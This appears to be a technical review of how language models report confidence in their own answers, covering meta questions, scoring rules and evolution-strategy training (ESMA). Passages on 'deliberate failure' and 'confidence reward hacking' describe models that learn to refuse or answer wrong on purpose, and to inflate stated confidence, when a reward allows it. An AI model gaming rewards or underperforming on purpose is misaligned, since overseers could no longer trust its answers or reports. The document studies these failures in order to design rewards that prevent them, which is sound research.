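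The meta question and P(IK) both belong to the third design. So does a question in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which asks whether a model could answer without a paragraph of background text. That study also collects a single Yes or No, partly because models from different companies use graded scales differently, which would distort comparisons between them.

*CALIBER* (2026) expresses the difference between judging before and after answering as two conditional probabilities:

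before = P(correct | question)

after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

It argues that training should use different targets for confidence reported before and after answering. A report made before answering should match the model's chance of solving the problem, and one made afterwards should match whether that particular answer is correct. A model can therefore give two different numbers for the same question without contradicting itself.

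### What separation gains

A model that has already given an answer may report high confidence just to justify it. If the model is asked for its confidence first and claims to know the answer, it may then guess instead of admitting that it doesn't. Asking the two questions in separate contexts prevents both effects, because the model can't see its response to the other question.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested how much a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, each with a proposed answer. The models rated the same answer twice, once when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation and once when it appeared in the user's message.

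Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. Calibration was also worse, with ECE 10 to 26 points higher on average, depending on the method.

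This is good evidence that models favour answers labelled as their own, but the calibration figures probably overstate the harm in normal use. The researchers asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and a general rise in confidence would increase the error for most of them. A uniform rise would also leave AUROC unchanged.

As an alternative to hiding the model's answer, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting it as if the user had written it, which reduces the bias and still lets the model check it. The argument for the meta question is stronger when the aim is to find out what a model can tell about its own knowledge, because a model that judges a visible answer well may just be good at grading answers, whoever wrote them.

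### What separation loses

A model with some randomness in its output might answer the question about brown, fibrous coal correctly with "lignite" 60% of the time, and incorrectly with "peat" 30% of the time and "anthracite" 10%. Before answering, the best confidence it can report is 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If it could see its answer and check it perfectly, it would report 100% for "lignite" and 0% for the others, for a perfect score of 0.

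The same randomness limits type 2 d′ in the two-question protocol. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Its best strategy is to say Yes to the first half and No to the second. If the researcher grades one random answer per question, the hit rate is 0.8, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 and d′ is 1.68. At temperature zero, the same reports separate right from wrong perfectly if the most probable answer is right throughout the first half and wrong throughout the second. The reports are equally good in both cases, but with random answers they sometimes concern a different answer from the one the researcher graded.

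Park and colleagues specify a temperature of zero for the example conversations they print, but do not state the temperature for their main results. P(IK) avoids the problem because its targets come from many sampled answers.

People also judge their answers more accurately after giving them. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave 97 volunteers 20 seconds to work on each anagram, then briefly showed them a word and asked whether it was the solution. Participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale from guessing to very confident. One group gave their rating after responding, another after seeing the word but before responding, and a third before seeing the word.

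In all three groups, decisions made with higher confidence were more often correct. Each step up the confidence scale multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.9 for people who rated their confidence after responding, 1.5 for those who rated it after seeing the word but before responding, and 1.3 for those who rated it before seeing the word. This last group also chose the low end of the scale more often.

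The group that had seen the word but not yet responded most closely matches a model facing a meta question, because the model has the full question and lacks only its answer. The evidence for that group is fairly weak, since its difference from the group that had already responded only just passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.046). Siedlecka and colleagues also note that people who had not yet responded may have silently decided on an answer before rating their confidence. If so, the experiment would understate the benefit of deciding first.

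For language models there is now a direct comparison. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for a percentage before answering, then for the answer, then for a percentage with the answer in view. These are the results for factual recall, which combine TriviaQA with two similar question sets:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
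|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Discrimination improved in all seven models, but only by 0.04 to 0.08. A gain this small in one model is comparable to the variation between repeated runs, so the best evidence for the improvement is its consistency across models. Calibration improved clearly in Mistral-Nemo and Llama and changed little in the others.

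Kale reports that the largest gains came in mathematics and suggests that working through a long solution reveals information that the question alone does not. For AUROC, the larger gain in mathematics depends on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 0.50 to 0.79. The other six models gained 0.02 to 0.04 in mathematics, less than each of them gained in factual recall. On logic problems, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 before answering to 0.70 afterward.

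The two percentages also came from differently worded prompts. The earlier prompt told the models to consider the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and the possible ways to fail. The later one asked only for the probability that the answer was correct. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the earlier prompt directs a model to consider how hard a question looks rather than whether it knows the answer.

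Seeing the answer may matter less than how well a model puts its confidence into words. Kale trained probes, simple classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activity. On factual recall, probes that used only the activity before answering reached an average AUROC of 0.70 across the five open models, compared with 0.66 for the confidence percentages those models stated after seeing their answers. The probes had an advantage because they learned from hundreds of answers already marked right or wrong, but the result suggests that much of the useful information is present before a model writes anything.

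Asking for confidence before the answer also takes less computation. Kale estimates that asking afterwards takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much, because the model has to produce the answer first. A system that asks beforehand can look a fact up or pass the question to a stronger model without generating an answer it won't use. Most of that saving disappears for someone who wants the answer anyway.

Kale and *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which uses the same sequence in English and Marathi, borrow two terms from memory research. They call the earlier judgement a "feeling of knowing" and the later one a "judgement of learning". Psychologists, however, use "judgement of learning" for a prediction about whether one will later remember something just studied. They usually call a judgement about an answer already given "retrospective confidence".

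### How the wording sets the threshold

Under the meta prompt, the model should answer Yes only when it is sure, but the prompt doesn't define a confidence threshold. One model could answer Yes above 60% confidence and another only above 95%, and both would be following the prompt. Type 2 d′ fully corrects for this difference only if the bell curves of confidence for correct and incorrect answers have equal width.

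The untrained models that Park and colleagues tested responded very differently to the same English prompt. Llama3.2 3B answered Yes for 15% of the questions, although it got 54% right. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered Yes for more than half, which was more than it got right.

Llama was cautious about reporting that it was sure, but it was still wrong on 39% of the questions where it did, compared with 46% of all questions. A strict threshold helps only if higher confidence goes with a higher chance of being correct. The untrained Qwen2.5 3B gave some of its highest values of D to wrong answers, so raising its threshold would have removed many correct Yes reports while leaving some of the most confident errors in place.

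Translation has an even larger effect. Park and colleagues ran the same protocol on the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B in Chinese, Spanish and Korean, using parallel sets of questions and prompts with the same structure. Their published accuracy, raw alignment and d′ imply that the model said Yes to about 93% of the questions in Chinese, 85% in Spanish and 26% in Korean. Its accuracy was 10% or lower in all three languages, so differences in knowledge can't explain the gap. The model may understand some of the prompts better than others, or it may produce the words for Yes and No more readily in some languages than in others. In either case, the share of Yes reports reveals little about how much the model knows.

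Looser wording can change the answer itself. Park and colleagues put "Do you know the answer?" before questions without restricting the reply to Yes or No. In one case, this produced the false denial about lignite. In another, the model had rightly admitted ignorance when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when the phrase was added. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either change happens, but they illustrate why a fixed reply format is useful. It stops the model from trying to answer the question again when asked whether it knows the answer.

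One way around the threshold problem is to avoid Yes and No answers. In the pairwise comparison that Steyvers and colleagues use as their other task, the model sees two different questions, picks the one it is more confident about and then answers both. It only has to rank the two questions, so it doesn't have to decide how much confidence is enough for a Yes. Among pairs where the model answers exactly one question correctly, the share in which it picked that question is a form of AUROC.

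The two-question protocol asks about one piece of trivia twice, in separate conversations, while pairwise comparison puts two pieces of trivia into one conversation. In pairwise comparison, the model chooses which question it is more sure of before it writes both answers, so the choice can influence them. The choice also shows only relative confidence. A model that is 90% sure of one answer and 80% sure of the other makes the same choice as a model that is 30% and 20% sure. The comparison can help decide which of two questions to send to a human expert, but it can't show whether either answer is safe to use.

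## What the joint reward encourages

The meta prompt tells a model to say Yes only if it is sure, without defining how sure. Training can settle this, because the points for each outcome determine when saying Yes pays. Park and colleagues train models with Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), which adds random noise to a model's weights, scores the resulting variants and moves the weights towards the better ones. The score for each pair of questions is the joint reward:

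R = C + A

C is 1 if the direct answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (It is unrelated to the C in the Brier decomposition.) A is 1 if the reply to the meta question matches, meaning Yes with a right answer or No with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. This gives four outcomes:

| | Says Yes | Says No |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

### A threshold at one half

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly. If it says Yes, it earns 2 points with probability p and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2p. If it says No, it earns 1 point either way. Yes is therefore the better reply when p is above one half. For example, Yes earns an average of 0.8 points at p = 0.4, which is less than the 1 point for No, and 1.6 points at p = 0.8.

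If a model always gives the same answer to a question, its chance of being right on that question is either 0 or 1. Then p is the share of right answers among the questions that the model can't tell apart. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that an answer's correctness is fixed once it is written, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about it.

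The joint reward gives a model no reason to distinguish a 1% chance from a 40% chance, since No is the best reply to both. It also doesn't push the probability of saying Yes towards p. If the model says Yes with probability q, its average reward is

q × 2p + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + q(2p − 1)

This is linear in q, so the best q is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. At p = 0.8, a model that says Yes 80% of the time earns 1.48 on average, while one that always says Yes earns 1.6. This is consistent with how D, the confidence computed from the Yes and No tokens, moves towards 0 and 1 during ESMA training. D can still rank answers, but this reward doesn't train the model to be right 90% of the time when D is 0.9.

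The threshold of one half is also looser than the wording of the prompt. Few people would call themselves sure of an answer with a 60% chance of being right, yet the reward favours Yes. Training did bring the share of Yes replies close to accuracy in all five models of the main comparison:

| Model | Says Yes, untrained | Says Yes, after ESMA | Accuracy after ESMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% | 38% | 42% |
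| Qwen2.5 3B | 18% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 68% | 61% |
| Gemma3 4B | 19% | 53% | 56% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 15% | 58% | 56% |

Four of the five had started out saying Yes much less often than they were right. A 50% threshold would explain the change, although it doesn't require the share of Yes answers to equal the share of correct ones. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right on every question should say Yes to all of them, even though it would be right on only about 60%.

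Averaged over many questions, the joint reward is accuracy plus raw alignment. ESMA therefore rewards raw alignment, which a model can raise by giving the same reply every time. A model that always says No scores 1 point per question, whatever its accuracy. The untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.96, and after ESMA it scored 1.11. With an accuracy of 42%, it would have scored 1 by always saying No and 0.84 by always saying Yes, so its replies must have carried some information about which answers were right.

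### Deliberate failure

Even when the aim is accurate reports, the reward needs to include correctness, because a model rewarded only for the match can make its reports accurate by making its answers wrong. At p = 0.8, a model that gives its best answer and says Yes gets a match 80% of the time, while a model that refuses to answer and says No gets a match every time, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

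| Strategy | Average reward for the match alone | Average joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, then Yes | p | 2p |
| Best answer, then No | 1 − p | 1 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, then No | 1 | 1 |

Training can produce this "deliberate" behaviour without any intention on the model's part, because it strengthens whatever scores well, and a model that refuses every question and always says No scores perfectly on the match. Asking the two questions in separate contexts doesn't prevent this, since the model can do both without any information passing between them.

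Under the joint reward, deliberate failure never earns more than the better of the other two strategies, and at p = 0.8 it earns 0.6 less. Park and colleagues are right that this removes the incentive to sacrifice correct answers. But the reward also gives a model no incentive to answer correctly when it says No, because a right answer then gains one point for correctness and loses one for the mismatch.

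This indifference matters when d′ is the measure of success. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with p = 0.8 and half with p = 0.4, and says Yes to the first half and No to the second. Its hit rate is 40/60, its false-alarm rate is 10/40 and its d′ is 1.11. If p in the second half then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the model still earns 130 points, but its d′ rises to 1.68. The rise occurs because the model's failures have become easier to predict, even though it gets ten fewer answers right and is no better at judging itself.

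A gain in d′ is therefore more convincing if accuracy does not fall. During ESMA training, accuracy fell by one point in Qwen2.5 1.5B and rose in the other four models. If the drop in Qwen2.5 1.5B consisted entirely of answers for which the model outputs No, it would explain about 0.05 of that model's 0.73 gain in d′.

Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 point to 1.5 would remove the indifference. Yes would then earn 2.5p on average and No would earn 1 + 0.5p. The threshold would still be one half, because a correct answer earns the extra half point after either reply. But after No, a correct answer would now earn half a point more than a wrong one.

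### Training on each half of the reward

To see what each term contributes, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B once with the joint reward, once with correctness alone, and once with the match alone. The last column gives the raw alignment each model would get by always answering No, which follows from its accuracy.

| Reward | Type 2 d′ | Accuracy | Raw alignment | Raw alignment if always No |
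|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.20 | 42.86% | 53.30% | 57.14% |
| Correctness only | 0.24 | 44.17% | 54.67% | 55.83% |
| Match only | 0.65 | 35.69% | 67.09% | 64.31% |
| Joint | 0.93 | 41.86% | 68.86% | 58.14% |

Training on correctness alone gave the highest accuracy and hardly changed d′, so the gain in d′ depends on the match term. When first trained on the match alone, the model answered "I don't know" to all the direct questions, as expected from the incentives, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Park and colleagues then lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The figures in the table come from the run with the lower rate.

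Even then, accuracy fell by seven points, and the published figures imply that the model said Yes to at most about a quarter of the questions. Its raw alignment was less than three points higher than if it had always said No, compared with almost eleven points for the joint reward. If the model said No on every correct answer it lost, those losses could account for roughly half of its gain in d′.

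The collapse is strong evidence that rewarding the match alone is unsafe at the normal learning rate. The gap between 0.65 and 0.93 is weaker evidence for the joint reward, because the two runs also differed in learning rate. The model trained only to match even ended with lower raw alignment than the jointly trained one, which suggests that its gentler training had not gone as far. The comparison also covers only one small model.

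### Why a squared penalty draws out the probability

Some training methods have the model state a confidence f and score it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty (f − C)². Rearranging the average penalty shows why it is lowest when f equals p, the chance of being right:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p. A report that is 20 points too high or too low adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) calls a rule strictly proper when the true probability is the only report with the best expected score, as it is here.

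This holds only if nothing else in the reward depends on f. Suppose human raters like a confident tone and effectively add 0.2 × f to the reward. The best report is then p + 0.1, which is ten percentage points too high, capped at 100%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* relates this kind of strategic inflation to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

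In practice, a model chooses from a limited set of confidence levels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *ConfTuner* that the best choice is the level closest to p, because the extra penalty depends only on the distance between f and p. If p is 0.667, the best choice on a percentage scale is 67%. If the only levels are 0% and 100%, the best choice switches from 0% to 100% at p = 0.5, as in the joint reward. The match term is a Brier score with two levels, because A = 1 − (f − C)² when Yes counts as f = 1 and No as f = 0.

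The square is essential when more levels are available. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes penalising the plain gap |f − C| between correctness and the probability a model gives to its chosen option. The average of this penalty is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p)

This is another straight line, so the best report is again 0% or 100%. At p = 0.7, a report of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 100% receives 0.30. The proposal would reward complete certainty on any question where the model is more likely right than wrong, even though it is meant to discourage inflated confidence.

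A logarithmic reward, by contrast, also draws out the probability. It pays ln f for a right answer and ln(1 − f) for a wrong one, so its average is p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) finds the best report by setting the slope of this average to zero:

p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0

The only solution is f = p, and it is a maximum because the slope falls as f increases. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, and the penalty grows without limit as f approaches 100%. For training, *Rewarding Doubt* adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

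### Adding correctness to a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence but not correct answers. At p = 0.8, a model that does its best and reports 80% has an average Brier penalty of 0.16. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports 0% has no penalty at all. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a correct answer:

reward = C − (f − C)²

If the model accurately reports its chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Deliberately failing gives a reward of 0, so a model with any chance of being right does better on average by trying to answer correctly. When f can only be 0 or 1, this reward becomes C + A − 1, which is the joint reward minus 1.

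The next table gives the highest average reward a model can get if it tries to answer correctly. One point is subtracted from the joint reward so that deliberate failure earns 0 in every column, or arbitrarily close to 0 in the logarithmic case.

| Chance of being right | Joint reward − 1 | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
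| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the Brier term, a higher chance of being right, p, always raises the expected reward, including on questions where the joint reward is indifferent. But the incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.17 for raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. With the logarithm, failing deliberately gives a higher expected reward than trying on every question where p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded scoring rule can avoid this problem and point out that the logarithm is unbounded.

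In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call deliberate failure "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. For a proper scoring rule, their condition is that a right answer given at the lowest confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Their proof assumes a continuous range of confidence, so it doesn't formally cover the joint reward. The joint reward still only just meets the same condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 1 after No.

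The weight of the Brier penalty also matters. If the penalty counts double, a right answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails the test. The model then earns a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong whenever p is below one half.

Tan and colleagues also report that models trained on practical datasets failed selectively under rewards that allow it, while rewards that meet their condition resisted it. One would expect selective failure from the logarithmic column, since failing is worthwhile only on the harder questions. It would also be harder to spot than the universal refusal in Park and colleagues' experiment, because the model would still answer easy questions correctly.

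### When false claims cost more

A threshold of one half suits a use in which a false claim of knowledge and a false denial do equal harm. In medicine, a false claim may do much more. One remedy is to change the 0 points for a wrong answer with Yes to a charge of k points. Yes then earns 2p − k(1 − p) on average, No still earns 1, and Yes is the better reply when

p > (1 + k) / (2 + k)

| Charge for a false claim (k) | Threshold for Yes |
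|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 98 | 99% |

If we subtract one point from every outcome, a right answer with Yes scores 1, No scores 0, and a wrong answer with Yes scores −(k + 1). At a threshold t, k + 1 equals t / (1 − t), which is the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers in tests.

A stricter threshold also widens the range of probabilities over which the model gains no reward from being right. With k at 8, a model with an 85% chance of being correct should output No, and its reward would then be the same if it stopped trying to answer. Adding a reward for every correct answer becomes more important as the threshold rises, and doing so doesn't change the threshold.

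A reward can also cover all thresholds at once. Building on earlier work, Tan and colleagues treat a stated confidence f as a commitment to answer at every threshold t below f. At each of these thresholds, a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses t / (1 − t). Answering gains points on average when t is below p and loses them when t is above p, so the best report is f = p. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − f)² for a right answer and −f² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

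Other weights change the penalty for errors in the report without changing the best report. Equal weight on all thresholds gives f points for a right answer and f + ln(1 − f) for a wrong one. At p = 0.7, stating 90% then lowers the average reward by 0.13 compared with stating 70%, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier term, either lowers it by 0.04. A model that could estimate its chances perfectly would report 70% under both rewards, but real models make errors, and the weights affect which way they err. When Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, rewards that punish overconfidence more tended to produce less confident models.

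If a model states well-calibrated probabilities, each user can choose a threshold after training. For example, a quiz app could accept answers at 50% confidence, while a clinic could require 95%. If a model is instead trained to say Yes at one threshold, users can choose a different one only if its token probabilities are available and someone uses already graded answers to estimate how likely the model is to be correct at each value of D.

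## How evolution strategies train the model

The joint reward is one number for each pair of questions, and it doesn't indicate which of a model's billions of weights should change. Reinforcement learning methods usually work this out by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the probabilities of the output tokens. An evolution strategy (ES) instead tries random changes to the weights and moves the model towards the changes that score well.

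### One generation with two weights

A model with only two weights, 0.40 and 0.30, can illustrate the method. Only the first weight affects the reward. In one generation, or round of training, a program makes four variants of the model. For each variant, it draws two random numbers from a bell curve, multiplies them by a noise strength of 0.1 and adds the results to the weights. It then gives all four variants the same question pairs and averages their joint rewards.

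| Variant | Random numbers | Weights | Average reward | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.35 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.5, −1 | 0.45, 0.20 | 1.11 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.5, 1 | 0.35, 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.2 |
| D | −1, 0.5 | 0.30, 0.35 | 1.03 | −1.4 |

The standardised score is the distance between a variant's reward and the average reward (1.10), measured in standard deviations (0.05). To update a weight, the program multiplies each variant's random number for that weight by the variant's standardised score, then averages the four products. For the first weight, this gives

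(1.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 1.4 × 1) / 4 = 0.75

The last two products are positive because variants C and D had a lower first weight and also scored below average. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.05 × 0.75, from 0.40 to 0.4375. All four variants contribute to the update, so the new model is not a copy of variant A, the best of the four.

The same calculation for the second weight gives −0.1, so that weight falls from 0.30 to 0.295. This change is due to chance, since the second weight has no effect on the reward. Using more variants makes such changes smaller but doesn't eliminate them, and they accumulate over hundreds of generations.

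### The full update

A real model goes through the same steps with billions of weights. If Rᵢ is the average reward of variant i, its standardised score is

Sᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and the update is

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ εᵢ

where N is the number of variants, α is the learning rate and εᵢ is the full list of random numbers for variant i. Each variant answers the direct question and the meta question with the same altered weights, so a single score can cover both conversations.

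Because the scores are standardised, multiplying every reward by ten or adding a constant to all of them does not change the update, so the same learning rate can suit different tasks and stages of training. But when all the variants perform equally well, standardising enlarges small chance differences in their scores to the usual spread, and the weights keep moving.

This version of ES comes from *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which used it to fine-tune every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights. Qiu and two of those colleagues, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, later worked on ESMA. Earlier researchers had mostly applied ES to networks with at most a few million weights, often with 10,000 or more variants per generation, while Qiu and colleagues needed only 30. They can't yet explain why so few are enough, but suggest that fine-tuning a language model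 may depend on a small number of directions among its billions of weights.

Qiu and colleagues save memory by storing only a seed for each variant, a short number from which a random number generator can reproduce the variant's noise. Storing the noise itself would take about 96 gigabytes for 32 variants of a model with 1.5 billion weights, at two bytes per random number. The program uses the seed to add noise to the model one layer at a time, collects the variant's answers, then regenerates the noise and subtracts it. It regenerates the noise once more for the final update.

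ES also avoids the memory that backpropagation requires. *ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its modified ES uses the same amount of memory as ordinary ES. On average, both used a tenth of the memory needed by the reinforcement learning method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and an eighteenth of that needed by another, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO compares several sampled outputs to the same prompt, and PPO limits how far each update can move the model.

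Qiu and colleagues use greedy decoding during training, so a variant always outputs the most probable next token. Each variant therefore gives the same answer to a question every time, and differences in score come from the weights rather than random sampling. Park and colleagues use the same update rule for ESMA but don't say whether they decode greedily during training.

### How well ES works on other tasks

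Qiu and colleagues tested ES mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. It raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the better of two GRPO versions reached 32.5%. They used the same settings for every ES run but tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

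Other groups have not confirmed this large advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO was more accurate in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Sun and colleagues found an average accuracy on school mathematics of 76.0% for ordinary ES, 77.7% for PPO and 78.3% for GRPO.

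The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown suggest why the comparisons disagree. Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% for ES and at most 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues reported 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO's score differs far more between the two studies than ES's does, so the advantage Qiu and colleagues found for ES may be largely due to a weak GRPO run. ES can train language models, but the evidence that it generally trains them better than reinforcement learning is weak.

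Qiu and colleagues also argue that models trained with ES are less likely to exploit flaws in a reward. When they rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols, but models trained with ES never did. ES does not always prevent this kind of problem, though, since Park and colleagues also used ES in the match-only run that collapsed into refusals.

### ESMA's settings

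Park and colleagues ran ESMA with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Variants per generation | 32 |
| Question pairs per variant | 256 |
| Generations | 750 |
| Noise strength | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 |

Each pair requires two responses, so the run produces 32 × 256 × 2 × 750 responses, or about 12.3 million. Most are a few words long. Training the 1.5B model took under four hours on two A100s, a type of processor common in AI research.

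The score of a single variant is imprecise. For the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average joint reward over 256 random pairs has a standard error of about 0.05, and the whole training run raises the average by only about 0.15. If all 32 variants answer the same questions, some of this error cancels out when they are compared, but one generation still gives only weak evidence about which changes help. ES works because useful movements keep pointing the same way, so their total grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the total of the chance movements grows only with the square root of that number.

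### Results on trivia questions

ESMA raised d′ in all five models of the main comparison. The published figures also include the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of false claims, which are questions where the model said Yes but answered wrongly. Each column lists the value before training first.

| Model | Type 2 d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False claims per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
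| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% | 288 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% | 99 → 153 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% | 121 → 185 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 20% → 69% | 19% → 33% | 99 → 149 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 17% → 73% | 12% → 39% | 56 → 174 |

Similar gains in d′ came from different changes in behaviour. Qwen2.5 1.5B said Yes, that it knew the answer, on the same share of its correct answers as before, but on less than half as many of its wrong ones. The other four models said Yes more often whether they were right or wrong, and their d′ rose because the hit rate increased more than the false-alarm rate.

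In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the hit rate rose by 0.93 on the z scale and the false-alarm rate by 0.62, so d′ rose by about 0.3. After training, the model made 64 more false claims and 147 fewer false denials per 1,000 questions. That is an improvement if the two errors do equal harm, which is the assumption behind the joint reward. If a false claim does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false denial, the trained model's Yes and No reports are worse than the original's. A user with access to the token probabilities could, however, set a stricter threshold.

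If the bell curves of confidence have unequal widths, part of the gain in d′ may come from the lower threshold. With a slope of 1.18, the steepest that Cacioli measured in other models, the 7B model's higher false-alarm rate would add about 0.11 to d′, roughly a third of its gain. The Llama model's gain is much larger, and the same effect would account for less than a quarter of it.

The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also shows that the reports became more informative. Training raised it to 75% in all three Qwen2.5 models, from 67% in the 1.5B model, 60% in the 3B model and 68% in the 7B model. If the bell curves had equal width, the d′ values after training would predict each trained model's AUROC to within one point. The 1.5B model's Yes and No reports, which used to carry less information than its token probabilities, therefore now carry at least as much.

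All three models also ended near the same AUROC, though they started from different levels and the largest has nearly five times as many weights as the smallest. Park and colleagues found much the same when they trained two models with 14 billion weights:

| Model | Type 2 d′ | AUROC | Raw alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 → 0.95 | 71% → 77% | 57% → 78% | 69% → 76% |
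| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.21 → 0.88 | 65% → 74% | 52% → 68% | 47% → 59% |

Park and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's small gain in d′ to its high starting point rather than its size, because the older Qwen1.5 gained far more with the same number of weights. This is a reasonable inference from two models. All seven trained models finished with a d′ between 0.88 and 1.02, which suggests that ESMA brings models up to a plateau near 1, so a model that starts close to it has little to gain. The plateau could come from the reward, the mix of easy and hard trivia questions, or a limit on how well a model can predict whether an answer it hasn't written yet will be correct.

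Raw alignment for Qwen2.5 14B rose 21 points to 78.0%, but the trained model would have scored 76.2% by always answering Yes when asked whether it knows the answer. Its d′, accuracy and raw alignment together imply that it now answers Yes on roughly 70% or more of the questions it gets wrong, up from about 15%. The joint reward encourages this because an accurate model has a better than even chance of being right on most questions, including many that it gets wrong.

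Park and colleagues don't report how much these results vary across training runs with different random noise. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment on short answers, four ES runs with the same settings earned nearly identical rewards, which is encouraging, but that was a different task.

### The unexplained rise in accuracy

ESMA raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B from 35.7% to 51.2%. Park and colleagues included correctness in the reward only to preserve what the model already knew, and they don't explain why accuracy rose so much. Accuracy also rose by 7 to 12 points in the 7B, Gemma and both 14B models.

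The 3B model probably did not learn thousands of new facts. Each variant receives only an average score over 256 question pairs, so the update contains very little information about any particular answer. When Park and colleagues trained the 1.5B model for correctness alone, its accuracy rose by just over one point.

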